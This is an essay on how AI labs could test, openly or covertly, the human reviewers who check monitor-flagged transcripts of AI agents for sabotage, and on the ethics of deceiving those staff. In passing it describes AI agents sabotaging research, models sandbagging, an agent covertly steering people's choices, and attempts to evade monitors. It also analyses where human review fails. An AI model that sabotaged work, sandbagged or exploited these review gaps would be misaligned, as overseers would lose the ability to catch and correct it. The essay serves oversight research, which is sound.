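# The Ethics of Deceiving Human Staff in AI Safety and Control Evaluations

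## Human reviewers at AI labs and the case for testing them

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI hand a large share of their research and engineering to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Other AI models check the agents' work for sabotage, and a small number of employees review what those models flag. A lab can test these employees by placing staged sabotage among the real cases and seeing whether anyone catches it. This is a *covert test* if the employees do not know at the time that they are being tested. Such a test can give the lab an estimate of how often employees catch sabotage, which it has no other good way of getting. But it also deceives the lab's staff, and psychologists, economists and employers have long disagreed about when such deception is acceptable.

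### How a case reaches a person

Review starts from a transcript, the record of what an agent read, wrote and ran during a task. A *monitor* is an AI model that reads these transcripts and flags suspicious actions. A *reviewer* is a human employee or contractor who looks at activity flagged by a monitor or sampled by the lab and decides whether to escalate or dismiss it. Monitoring and review both happen after the agent has acted, which is why *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses the term "offline monitoring". It is meant to alert staff soon enough to undo the damage and prevent a repeat, not to stop the action itself.

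Anthropic described its own version in an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Two automated monitors read the transcripts. One sees only what the agent wrote, and the other also sees the material the agent received. A second automated stage then removes common kinds of false alarm, discarding 95% of the flags from one of the monitors, and summarizes the rest so that the most worrying actions come to the top. Researchers who specialize in AI control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm) read about 50 transcripts a week. When one of them finds something strange, a report is posted on the company's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it.

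Human reviewers see only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that AI systems produce at the labs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a November report from the safety organization Apollo Research, compiles the figures that the labs have disclosed. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, and reviewers see at most one transcript in a million. For OpenAI, Apollo infers that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the agents' coding sessions went up for review.

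Nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week, but reading 50 can be enough if the filters pick the right ones. Reviewers must then judge those 50 correctly. If a reviewer dismisses a real case of sabotage, it goes unaddressed even though every earlier layer worked.

### What the labs have tested, and what they have not

A lab can easily count the cases its reviewers escalate, but not the ones they wrongly dismiss, because nobody knows which those are. The usual solution is the *seeded item*, a staged case with a known right answer that testers place among real work.

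Labs already test their monitors in roughly this way. They construct transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned AI might take, called synthetic attacks, and check whether the monitors flag them. Anthropic also tested the next stage, a second filter, by putting five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's real traffic. The filter surfaced four. This check was useful, but the sample was so small that a 95% confidence interval for the filter's true detection rate runs from about 28% to 99%. Outsiders have tested the monitors too. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitors, and Apollo has run similar campaigns on products from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

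Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers. They cite Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and they note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. In its April update, Anthropic had also said that it had not evaluated the quality of its follow-up investigations after escalation. It expected them to catch blatant misbehavior but thought they might miss subtler kinds where the evidence was ambiguous. No lab appears to have published a test of its own reviewers by early December 2026.

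The closest published evidence is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). Its 25 human auditors, whose experience of AI safety varied, reviewed records of AI research projects and judged whether someone had sabotaged the work. They struggled even though they had a written definition of sabotage, detailed instructions and AI assistance, and finding sabotage was their only task. A reviewer at a lab comes across a suspicious transcript during routine work, with no assurance that any of it is sabotage. The auditors' difficulties are therefore a bad sign for lab reviewers, but they cannot be used to estimate how often those reviewers would miss sabotage. The wider literature does not provide that estimate either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, describes the field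 as split between controlled experiments on mostly artificial checking tasks and largely conceptual work.

There is some direct evidence that reviewers at a lab make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's human reviewers wrongly dismissed some monitor flags as false positives. The flags concerned training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At the time, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Reading an agent's transcript is a different task, so the error rate, which Anthropic did not give, may differ. Still, this is the kind of mistake that a test of reviewers is meant to catch, and Anthropic found it only after the fact.

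### Two proposals for measuring reviewers

GovAI complains that outsiders cannot judge the labs' oversight from what the labs publish. OpenAI, for example, has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. As GovAI points out, that means little if employees only notice the obvious cases. One of GovAI's five recommendations directly concerns reviewers: labs should report the share of synthetic attacks sent to human reviewers that the reviewers escalate. GovAI also recommends that the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones; otherwise, this share would be uninformative.

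Apollo proposes that testers plant flaws across all agent activity and that the lab report the share that gets past monitors and reviewers combined. This would be part of a transparency standard drawn up by a US government center, with labs reporting to officials or in their published safety reports. Apollo would also extend the idea beyond review to the senior staff who approve large decisions, such as deploying a model, by measuring the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals they override. In support, it cites a recent trial, published by Anthropic, in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly favoring 86% of the time.

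A regulator would want both GovAI's figure and Apollo's, because either one alone can be misleading. Suppose monitors flag 90% of seeded items, filters let through 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 75% of what reaches them. The chain catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54% of the items. GovAI's figure would be 75%, the share that reviewers escalate, and Apollo's would be 46%, the share that the whole chain misses. Suppose that at a second lab monitors flag 60%, filters let through 90%, and reviewers never make a mistake. That chain also catches 54%, so Apollo's figure would be the same for both labs, although only the first has a problem with its reviewers. GovAI's figure would distinguish the two labs, but it would give the second a perfect score even though nearly half the sabotage went undetected there.

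Apollo's report defines the miss rate as the share of flaws that "neither AI monitors nor human personnel identify". Taken literally, this leaves out a flaw that a monitor flags and a reviewer then dismisses, which is the failure Apollo most wants to expose. Such a flaw should count as a miss, and the calculation above treats it as one.

Neither proposal explicitly requires the lab to conceal the tests from reviewers. The reason for concealment comes from a footnote in the Apollo report, which warns that such tests probably overstate real-world detection because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. But the degree of concealment can vary. In an *announced program*, staff know that testing goes on but not when a test will come or which items are staged. Airport screening, one of the two precedents that Apollo cites, conceals the staged item but not the fact that testing takes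 place. Medical laboratories, the other precedent, conceal less, since their staff can tell which samples are tests and lack only the correct results.

### Why not a checklist?

A lab may still need to test its reviewers even if it trains them, gives them clear criteria and lets them stop an agent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses similar safeguards in a legal setting. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An auditor could turn the article into a checklist: whether the overseer has been warned about the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. A company could pass every item while its overseers caught nothing,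 because the checklist covers what the company has provided, not what the overseers do with it. The paper adds that, without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

As an alternative, Langer and colleagues propose observing overseers at work for a set period and recording whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions. They acknowledge that this requires expertise in running experiments on people, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the tests as systems and staff change. They would accept a mix of checklists and empirical tests, with the tests used where a checklist leaves the matter open.

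The objection that testing costs too much looks weak for the leading labs. They already have synthetic attacks built for their monitors, and a tester could slip one into the queue of cases their reviewers already work through. Repetition is a bigger problem for them than for most, since new models arrive every few months and a lab may learn little about this autumn's agents from last spring's result. Langer and colleagues argue for testing people's performance, which a lab could do openly, so none of this is an argument for deception. To justify a covert test on these grounds, a lab would first have to show that an open one gave misleading results.

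### One covert test from start to finish

In the simplest version, a tester stages one act of sabotage to test one reviewer. The tester writes a plan and the lab's head of safety approves it, so at this point two people know. The tester might be an employee or an outsider. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and test their safety claims, and such an evaluator could also run this test. At a university, the plan would also go to an *ethics review board*, a committee that approves research on people before it starts (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB). A lab testing its own employees may have no such committee. It could, however, use *authorized deception*, which means asking the reviewers well ahead of time to agree that the lab will sometimes mislead them, without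 saying how or when.

The tester next prepares a transcript that a reviewer clearly ought to escalate, and records the right answer before anyone else reads it. The test should also include a harmless transcript, since otherwise a reviewer who escalated everything would get full marks. The tester records both transcripts in a private log so that nobody later mistakes them for evidence about the lab's real agents. A third person now has to know about the test: the incident lead, who takes charge when a reviewer escalates a case. The incident lead learns how to recognize the staged transcript and call off the response.

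The tester then plants the transcript. Inserting it at the start, among the agents' ordinary work, tests the whole chain, but the filters may well drop it before any person sees it. Placing it directly in the reviewer's queue tests only the reviewer, and probably means telling the engineer who runs the queue. The reviewer, unaware of the test, takes the transcript for a real one. If the lab has only kept quiet about the test, that is *nondisclosure*, which means withholding a fact without saying anything false. If a manager has told the reviewer that the extra cases come from a new monitor on trial, that is a *cover story*, a false account of the task's purpose that keeps the reviewer from guessing the real one.

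If the reviewer dismisses the transcript, the tester records a miss and the reviewer goes on to the next case. If the reviewer escalates it instead, colleagues who see the report on Slack will also be deceived into believing that one of the company's agents has attempted sabotage. The incident lead then has to step in before any of them shuts down real work.

A lab can learn almost nothing about how good its reviewers are from one test, so it would have to repeat the test, but the small number of human reviews limits how often it can do so. Staging one act of sabotage a week, among 50 real cases, would give it 52 results in a year. If the reviewers caught 42 of them, the true catch rate for the team as a whole could still plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. Staging five a week would narrow the range, but the reviewers would then spend a noticeable part of their time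 on fakes.

The last step is *debriefing*. The tester tells the reviewer which transcripts were staged and why, and addresses any distress or false belief the test has caused. Colleagues who saw the escalation need to be told too. If the tester debriefs the reviewer the same afternoon, the rest of the team may know about the tests by the next morning. But if the tester waits until the year's round is over, someone who escalated in January could believe until December that an agent had really tried to sabotage the company's research.

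## Why a reviewer who expects a test behaves differently

The argument for concealment in Apollo's footnote is that reviewers who suspect a test will catch more than they normally do. That is plausible. A warned reviewer might become better at telling sabotage from harmless work, or might just escalate more of everything, sabotage included.

### Catching more without judging better

Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory. A reviewer who escalates sabotage scores a hit, and one who dismisses it scores a miss. Escalating a harmless transcript is a false alarm. The theory assumes that every transcript strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and that the reviewer escalates whatever lies above some threshold. Sabotage tends to look more suspicious than harmless work, but the two overlap, so no threshold gets every case right. *Sensitivity*, written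 d′, measures how far apart the two kinds of transcript lie in the reviewer's eyes:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64.

Suppose a reviewer escalates 50% of sabotage transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. Then d′ is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. A manager warns the team that a test is coming, and the reviewer lowers the threshold for escalating, which raises the rates to 80% and 21%. Since z(21%) is about −0.80, d′ is still 0.84 + 0.80 = 1.64. The reviewer catches more sabotage but is no better at telling it apart from harmless transcripts. In a queue of 50 transcripts a week, nearly all harmless, false alarms would rise from two or three a week to ten or eleven, and a reviewer would be unlikely to keep that up after the test. If the hit rate had risen to 80%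 while false alarms stayed at 5%, d′ would have been about 2.5, and the reviewer would have become better at recognizing sabotage.

GovAI's proposed metric, the share of synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate, would rise from 50% to 80% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, a lab also needs the false-alarm rate. A lab running a covert test can get this rate with almost no extra work, because the real transcripts in the queue are presumably nearly all harmless. An open test needs a good number of harmless transcripts of its own.

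### What happens when targets are rare

People also change their thresholds without being warned, depending on how often they come across what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

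Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in professionals when they repeated the experiment with 125 newly trained airport screeners, who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. The screeners were worse at finding threats when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when half did.

The screeners knew that this was an evaluation, and they still did worse when threats were rare. That result counts against the view that a test must be secret to be realistic. An open test may overstate how well reviewers perform partly because testers usually include a lot of sabotage, and a lab could make sabotage rarer in its tests without deceiving anyone.

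*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013) reports the experiment closest to a covert test of reviewers. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists in a hospital's breast-screening service. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part in a study, but they learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None reported recognizing one as out of place. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists.

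False alarms were also more common in the declared session, at 27% against 20%, although this could be due to chance. These rates give a d′ of about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the session. If the radiologists had only lowered their thresholds enough to raise false alarms from 20% to 27%, their hit rate would have risen from 70% to about 77%, but it rose to 88%. So they seem to have distinguished cancers from normal cases better, as well as calling more images abnormal, though 50 cancers and 50 normal cases are too few to be confident about the difference in d′.

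Evans and colleagues attribute the 18-point gap to the rarity of cancer in ordinary screening. They doubt that motivation explains it, because they would expect radiologists to try harder for what look like real patients than in an obvious laboratory exercise. But the laboratory session also took the radiologists away from their clinical duties, and a false alarm there could not lead to a biopsy. The design cannot show how much of the gap came from the frequency of cancer and how much from knowing about the experiment. The difference matters to an AI lab because only the effect of knowing is a reason to conceal anything.

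Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the change in d′ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Still, if rarity has little effect on d′, any real gain in d′ in the radiologists' declared session probably came from something else, such as closer attention.

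It is less clear that these findings apply to people reading transcripts. Most of the experiments involved finding an object in a cluttered picture. A lab reviewer can more often see the suspicious action and must decide whether it amounts to sabotage, which is closer to sorting cases into categories. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting experiments in which rarity had the opposite effect. When people judged items one at a time without feedback, they widened the category as targets became rare, counting milder cases they would earlier have let pass. With feedback, they narrowed it instead. A lab reviewer seldom finds out whether a dismissal was correct, so months without sabotage could conceivably make reviewers more likely to flag mild cases. I would not assume the 30% miss rate from the clinic applies to them.

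### Declared and disguised samples

Medical laboratories provide evidence on what people do when they can recognize a test. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) ran programs in which laboratories analyzed samples whose contents the organizers already knew. Some samples came openly by mail as tests, while others were disguised as ordinary patients' samples.

Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, reported on 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone treatment facilities. The facilities passed on the CDC's samples as though they came from patients. Individual laboratories missed between 11% and 94% of the barbiturate samples and between zero and 100% of the cocaine samples. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests than with routine ones. The laboratories varied so much that an average gap between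 declared and disguised performance would describe few of them.

A fair comparison requires sending laboratories similar samples both as announced tests and disguised as routine work, including some drug-free samples to measure false positives. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, set up a pilot of this kind with 50 commercial laboratories, using drug concentrations like those left by casual use. But these laboratories were volunteers, and a laboratory that is careless with routine work has good reason not to volunteer.

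The extra work people can do when they recognize a test is a stronger argument for concealment than the low-prevalence effect, because making sabotage rare in an open test would not remove it. A laboratory that recognizes a test can repeat the analysis or check it by a second method. A reviewer who recognizes one can read the whole transcript instead of the summary, open the code the agent changed and ask a colleague for a second opinion. These steps would improve discrimination, but only while the test lasted.

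The drug-testing figures are four decades old, and the laboratories were businesses with customers to keep. A salaried reviewer who reads 50 transcripts a week has less to gain from treating a test differently, and may already read each one closely. I think the effect probably runs in the same direction at an AI lab, but it could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

### How seeding changes what it measures

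If a tester plants sabotage often enough, reviewers see it regularly and catch it more easily. This can distort the test's results even when the tester conceals which items are staged.

Psychologists have used this as a remedy. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing misses of rare targets, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. This method also increased false alarms.

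Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets through the task instead, much as a lab would spread seeded items through a queue. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary trials. The experimenters mixed in 50 more trials, all containing a T, which raised the overall share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. A later experiment suggested that they improved because targets seemed more common, not because they received feedback on the extra trials.

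The second experiment, in which students now looked for either a T or an O, is more troubling for a lab. In one version, every extra trial contained the same letter, and students got better at finding that letter but showed no improvement on the other. If a tester keeps planting agents that falsify test results, for example, reviewers may become good at spotting that and no better at anything else. The lab's measured catch rate would rise, but it would become a worse and worse guide to how well reviewers catch sabotage the tester had not thought of.

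People may also be more likely to miss a rare kind of target, even when targets as a whole are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A tester should therefore vary the sabotage and use any one kind sparingly. That makes the test more realistic but leaves the lab with very few results for each kind.

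Telling people about the seeding does not solve the problem. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) told participants that they were adding many extra images with targets, and why. They assumed that nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a clinic, although Evans and colleagues had already planted cases among those read by some who had consented. The additions raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the first of two experiments, participants took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under a double-reading scheme without the extra images. In the second, which used more realistic images of tumors, hits and false alarms both rose, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Much of the apparent improvement came from a lower threshold for reporting a target, as in the worked example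 above.

The boost in catch rate from expecting a test matters a lot if the lab tests for one quarter, publishes the figure and stops. It matters much less if the lab keeps planting tests indefinitely, because the boosted rate is then the real one, at least for the kinds of sabotage the tester plants. Airports that project false threat images into X-rays of passengers' bags may get better screening this way, as well as a measurement. But constant testing may also lead reviewers to assume that any alarming transcript is only a test.

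### How many seeded items a lab needs

A lab could avoid these distortions by planting very little, but it would then learn very slowly. Suppose reviewers catch all of 30 seeded items. If their true miss rate were 10%, they would still have a 0.9³⁰ = 4% chance of a perfect score. The usual convention is to rule out only those miss rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. In general, after n items and no misses, the upper bound p on the miss rate solves

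(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 items this gives 9.5%, so reviewers who catch all 30 could still miss nearly one act of sabotage in ten. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 items with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

At two seeded items a week, 30 items take 15 weeks and 59 take about 30, long enough for new agents to replace the old ones. These bounds also apply only to the team as a whole. If five reviewers share the 30 items equally, each sees six, and a reviewer who catches all six could still have a miss rate as high as 39%. Evans and colleagues had the same problem with their planted mammograms and treated all 14 radiologists as a single observer.

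Even two staged transcripts a week may be too many. Mixed in with 50 real ones, they make up nearly 4% of what reviewers read, which is far more sabotage than reviewers would normally see if real sabotage is extremely rare. Evans and colleagues kept cancer at about 1% of cases to avoid changing the radiologists' expectations. To stay at 1% with a queue this size, a lab could plant only one transcript every two weeks and would need well over two years to reach 59. The hospital had thousands of mammograms to hide its cases among. An AI lab's reviewers read so few transcripts that a test probably can't be both realistic and quick.

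A lab would find it even harder to show that an open test misleads. It would need roughly 80 seeded items in each of the open and covert versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the radiologists' (12% against 30%). At two items a week, the covert version alone would take 40 weeks. The lab would also have to deceive its reviewers to find out whether deceiving them was necessary. It might do so once, to measure how much open tests overstate performance, and then correct later open results accordingly. But the correction would rest on only about 80 items per version, and it might not hold for new reviewers or new agents.

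### Testing without deception

An open test is much faster than a covert one. A lab could tell its reviewers that it was running an exercise and give them 59 sabotaged transcripts and 59 harmless ones. At their usual pace, they would finish in less than two and a half weeks, and the lab could measure both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. It could also compare reviewers, or test the same transcripts with and without an AI-written summary. But it could not learn whether people read as carefully during ordinary work. It could make the sabotage rarer, but at a rate of 1%, an exercise with 30 sabotaged transcripts would require 3,000 in total, or 60 weeks of reading. The main practical advantage of a covert test is that the harmless cases come from the real queue, which reviewers have to read anyway.

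A simulation can reproduce more of the job. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a plan to test about 240 airport screeners on software that imitated the controls of a real X-ray machine. Each screener would examine mock bags from a set of 1,000 for two hours without a break, so that the researchers could see whether performance declined. About a tenth of the bags held a bomb or parts of one. The same bags also appeared without the threat, so a difference in the screeners' answers was unlikely to come from the other contents. A lab could copy this by pairing each sabotaged transcript with a clean version of the same task and presenting both in a replica of the review queue. The lab would learn how fatigue, workload and the design of the queue affect reviewers, but not how often they miss sabotage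 in real work, because a tenth of the test cases would contain sabotage and everyone would know that the consequences were imaginary.

A lab can also go back over cases that its reviewers have already dismissed. This is the only one of these methods that examines decisions made when the stakes were real. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss it as a way of showing that an overseer has relied too heavily on a machine. They point out that a single decision will rarely prove this and that re-enacting the process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Expert review of the records is more practical, and the experts could check time stamps for signs of inattention. At an AI lab, for example, time stamps might show that someone dismissed a 200-page transcript after 20 seconds, which is too little time to have read it.

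Re-review cannot measure a miss rate, however, because nobody knows the right answers. Two reviewers who agree may both be wrong, and Chen and Howe note earlier findings that a second searcher tends to miss the same targets as the first. The old cases may also have contained no sabotage. Re-review is good at exposing careless work and finding particular mistakes, such as when Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flags on training environments.

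If reviewers do badly, the lab will want to know why, and a covert test is a poor way to find out. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how the CDC sent trained staff to laboratories that had struggled with its mailed samples. The staff went through each laboratory's procedures using samples of known content, found the source of the errors and helped correct them. An AI lab could similarly have someone sit beside a reviewer who works through a staged case aloud. This would take an hour or two and give no estimate of how often reviewers fail, but it might reveal that they never open the files an agent has changed.

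A lab ought to begin with an open test, because it probably shows reviewers at their best. If reviewers miss 40% of the sabotage when they know it is there, the lab can conclude that its review is inadequate without deceiving anyone. The volunteers in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage* did poorly under roughly those conditions. A covert test is worth considering when reviewers do well on the open test and the lab wants to rely on that result, for instance by telling a regulator that human review would catch most of what its monitors flag.

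## What counts as deceiving a reviewer, and what makes it wrong

A lab that decides an open test is not enough still has to choose how much to hide from its reviewers, and some covert tests deceive people far more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a belief that one knows or thinks is false. This doesn't require saying anything. In one of the entry's examples, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden so that Evelyn will think she is seeing a rabbit. A tester who plants a staged transcript does much the same thing. A lab can therefore withhold information without telling its reviewers anything false, and still deceive them with the transcript.

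Withholding information is not always deception. Some philosophers hold that hiding a truth from people deceives them only if they end up believing something false. On this view, hiding the capital of Estonia from someone would not deceive them if they were left not knowing it, but it could if they ended up thinking it was Riga.

### Six designs, from least to most deceptive

The last four designs below assume that reviewers do not know the lab runs such tests.

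| Design | What the reviewer wrongly believes | Who causes the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Blind test that the reviewer knows is a test | Nothing; the reviewer just lacks the answers | Nobody |
| Seeded items in an announced program | At times, that a particular staged transcript is real | The tester who plants it |
| Seeded items that nobody has told reviewers about | That the staged transcript is real, and that the queue contains only agents' real work | The tester, and the managers who let the assumption stand |
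| Cover story | Also that the extra cases have some other purpose, such as trying out a new monitor | The manager who says so |
| Staged emergency | That an agent is doing damage now and people must act | The tester, and everyone who knows and plays along |
| False feedback | Something untrue about the reviewer's own performance | The manager who gives the feedback |

Anthropic ran a test of the first kind in January 2026, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide the sabotage, and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five. Sam Bowman, a co-author who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. Bowman knew this was an exercise, had received its rules,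 and knew the task was to label each model as a saboteur or benign. The organizers withheld which models were the saboteurs.

Bowman labeled all five correctly, assigning a probability above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each benign model. The automated agent had exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own, and Bowman identified the other two by reading the transcripts the agent had scored as most worrying. Nobody deceived Bowman, and a wrong label would have been an ordinary error of judgment.

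Honest blind tests can also expose serious weaknesses. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Jordan and Joseph describe a similar game at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which auditors had to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. The auditors could not reliably tell these models from benign ones. But like any open test, these games cannot show whether people would notice a bad model during routine work.

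The next two designs can use the same staged transcript, but without an announcement, reviewers are wrong about the whole queue and not just one item in it.

In either case, the reviewers who do best end up with the more alarming false belief. A reviewer who dismisses the staged transcript thinks a real agent did some harmless work, while one who escalates it may think a real agent attempted sabotage and will tell colleagues so in good faith. Many philosophers hold that deception has to be intentional, so the tester, not the reviewer, would be deceiving those colleagues. An incident lead who knows the truth and says nothing would also be deceiving them under broader definitions that include deliberately letting someone keep believing a falsehood.

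A cover story is the first design that requires an outright lie. A staged emergency may not require one, since it can be staged with false alerts alone, but it makes people act under pressure and involves staff who never review transcripts. False feedback comes last because it concerns the reviewer personally and its effects can outlast the test. For example, a tester might tell a reviewer who has missed nothing that they missed three cases, to see whether they start escalating more. This wouldn't measure how well the person normally works.

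Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, finds no good argument that a flat lie is worse, other things being equal, than deceiving by implication, but he sees a large gap between misleading people and merely not revealing something. If he is right, the biggest moral step in the table is probably from announced to unannounced seeding, not from silence to lying. Unless reviewers know that some transcripts are staged, putting a staged one in the queue misleads them by implying that it is real, and adding a cover story makes the deception only somewhat worse. If they do know, the lab is only withholding which ones are staged.

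### What experimenters and their subjects call deception

Many experimental economists define deception differently, treating false statements as deception and most omissions as acceptable. They have a strong norm against deceiving subjects but disagree about what it covers. In *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021) analyzed survey responses from 756 experimental economists and 445 students from the subject pools of three universities. Both groups rated seven practices from 1 (not deceptive at all) to 7 (extremely deceptive). All seven were gray areas, because the researchers assumed that experimenters should avoid explicit lies.

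The economists gave their highest rating, 5.3, to the use of confederates, who are people or computers that follow the experimenter's script without the subjects' knowledge. The students rated this 4.2. They gave their highest rating, 4.5, to field experiments that get people to make an unpaid effort without telling them they are in an experiment, which the economists rated 3.2. The two groups disagreed even more about whether each practice would be appropriate for an important question that had no other good way of being answered. Of the seven practices, economists found these field experiments the most appropriate and students found them the least appropriate.

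An unannounced seeded item combines the practice the economists considered most deceptive with the one the students considered most deceptive. The reviewer doesn't know about the test, and the "agent" in the transcript is following the tester's script. Reviewers would be in the students' position, so the students' view should count for more in predicting their reaction. But the students may have objected partly to the unpaid effort, which wouldn't apply to salaried reviewers.

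Charness and colleagues summarize an earlier survey by Krawczyk, in which 143 researchers and about 400 students generally considered false statements worse than omissions. Their own survey does not compare the two directly, but its ratings suggest that this is not a firm rule. In the students' version of another scenario, the experimenter announced that the tenth round would be the last and then ran ten more. The students rated that at 4.2, below the 4.5 for not telling people about an experiment at all. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ in other ways, but it gives a lab little reason to assume that its staff will forgive silence more readily than a lie.

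Students disliked secret participation even though they were not especially strict about deception in general. When asked how unethical it was to deceive subjects, they gave an average rating of 2.8, compared with the economists' 4.7.

Charness and colleagues also asked the economists for alternatives. In place of confederates, the economists most often suggested telling subjects that some of what they would see was fictitious, without saying which parts. Telling reviewers that their queue will include seeded items applies the same idea.

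### Four accounts of the wrong

Philosophers explain in several ways why deception is wrong, when it is wrong. In *Lying To Our Children*, Millum (2024) sorts these explanations into three kinds: the consequences of deception, the breach of trust, and interference with people's ability to decide for themselves. Millum includes in the third kind the explanation that the deceiver uses someone merely as a means.

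Researchers who deceive people at work often defend it by its consequences. In the study *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, healthy students visited doctors and gave false accounts of their health. The researchers justified this by arguing that they protected the doctors' confidentiality, exposed them to minimal risk and stood to gain valuable knowledge. Unannounced seeding does well by this standard. A reviewer spends time reading a transcript and perhaps worries after an escalation, but suffers little else if the results are kept out of performance reviews. A cover story adds almost no harm. But a staged emergency could keep people up all night or lead them to shut down real work, and false feedback could persuade a good reviewer to quit.

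The trust account focuses instead on the relationship between the deceiver and the person deceived. People who trust someone assume that person means well by them, and discovering a deception may make them reconsider. Millum lists four things that make a betrayal worse: more ill will behind it, a greater change in how the deceived person sees the relationship, a closer relationship to begin with, and a subject that matters more to the deceived person. A lab that tests its reviewers presumably bears them no ill will, and one fake transcript need not change how they see their employer. A cover story might, because a reviewer who learns that a manager lied about the extra cases will wonder what else was untrue. False feedback is worse by nearly all of these measures, because it comes from someone the reviewer works with closely and concerns the reviewer's own competence.

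Covert tests betray much less trust when staff know about the program in advance. In *Exploring the usability of simulated patient methodology in dental clinics*, one dentist in Western Australia thought covert test calls could be ethical if clinics knew to expect them, even without knowing who the callers would be. But according to *Simulation-based education*, clinicians who treat an actor sent in as a patient may still feel betrayed when they find out, even if they consented months earlier.

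On the autonomy account, deception is wrong because it stops people from making decisions that are theirs to make. Millum gives the example of a woman who collects money for cancer research but plans to spend it on a holiday, which takes away the donor's right to decide where the money goes. It is harder to say what decision a seeded item takes from a reviewer. Reviewers do not generally choose which transcripts they read, and the tester wants their own unprompted judgment of the seeded one. They do lose the choice of whether to be tested, but employers routinely assess people's work without asking each time. A staged emergency more clearly interferes with people's own decisions, for instance if someone misses a child's birthday to deal with it. False feedback may do the most damage to autonomy, because reviewers use what they know about their own performance to decide when to rely on their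 judgment and whether to stay in the job.

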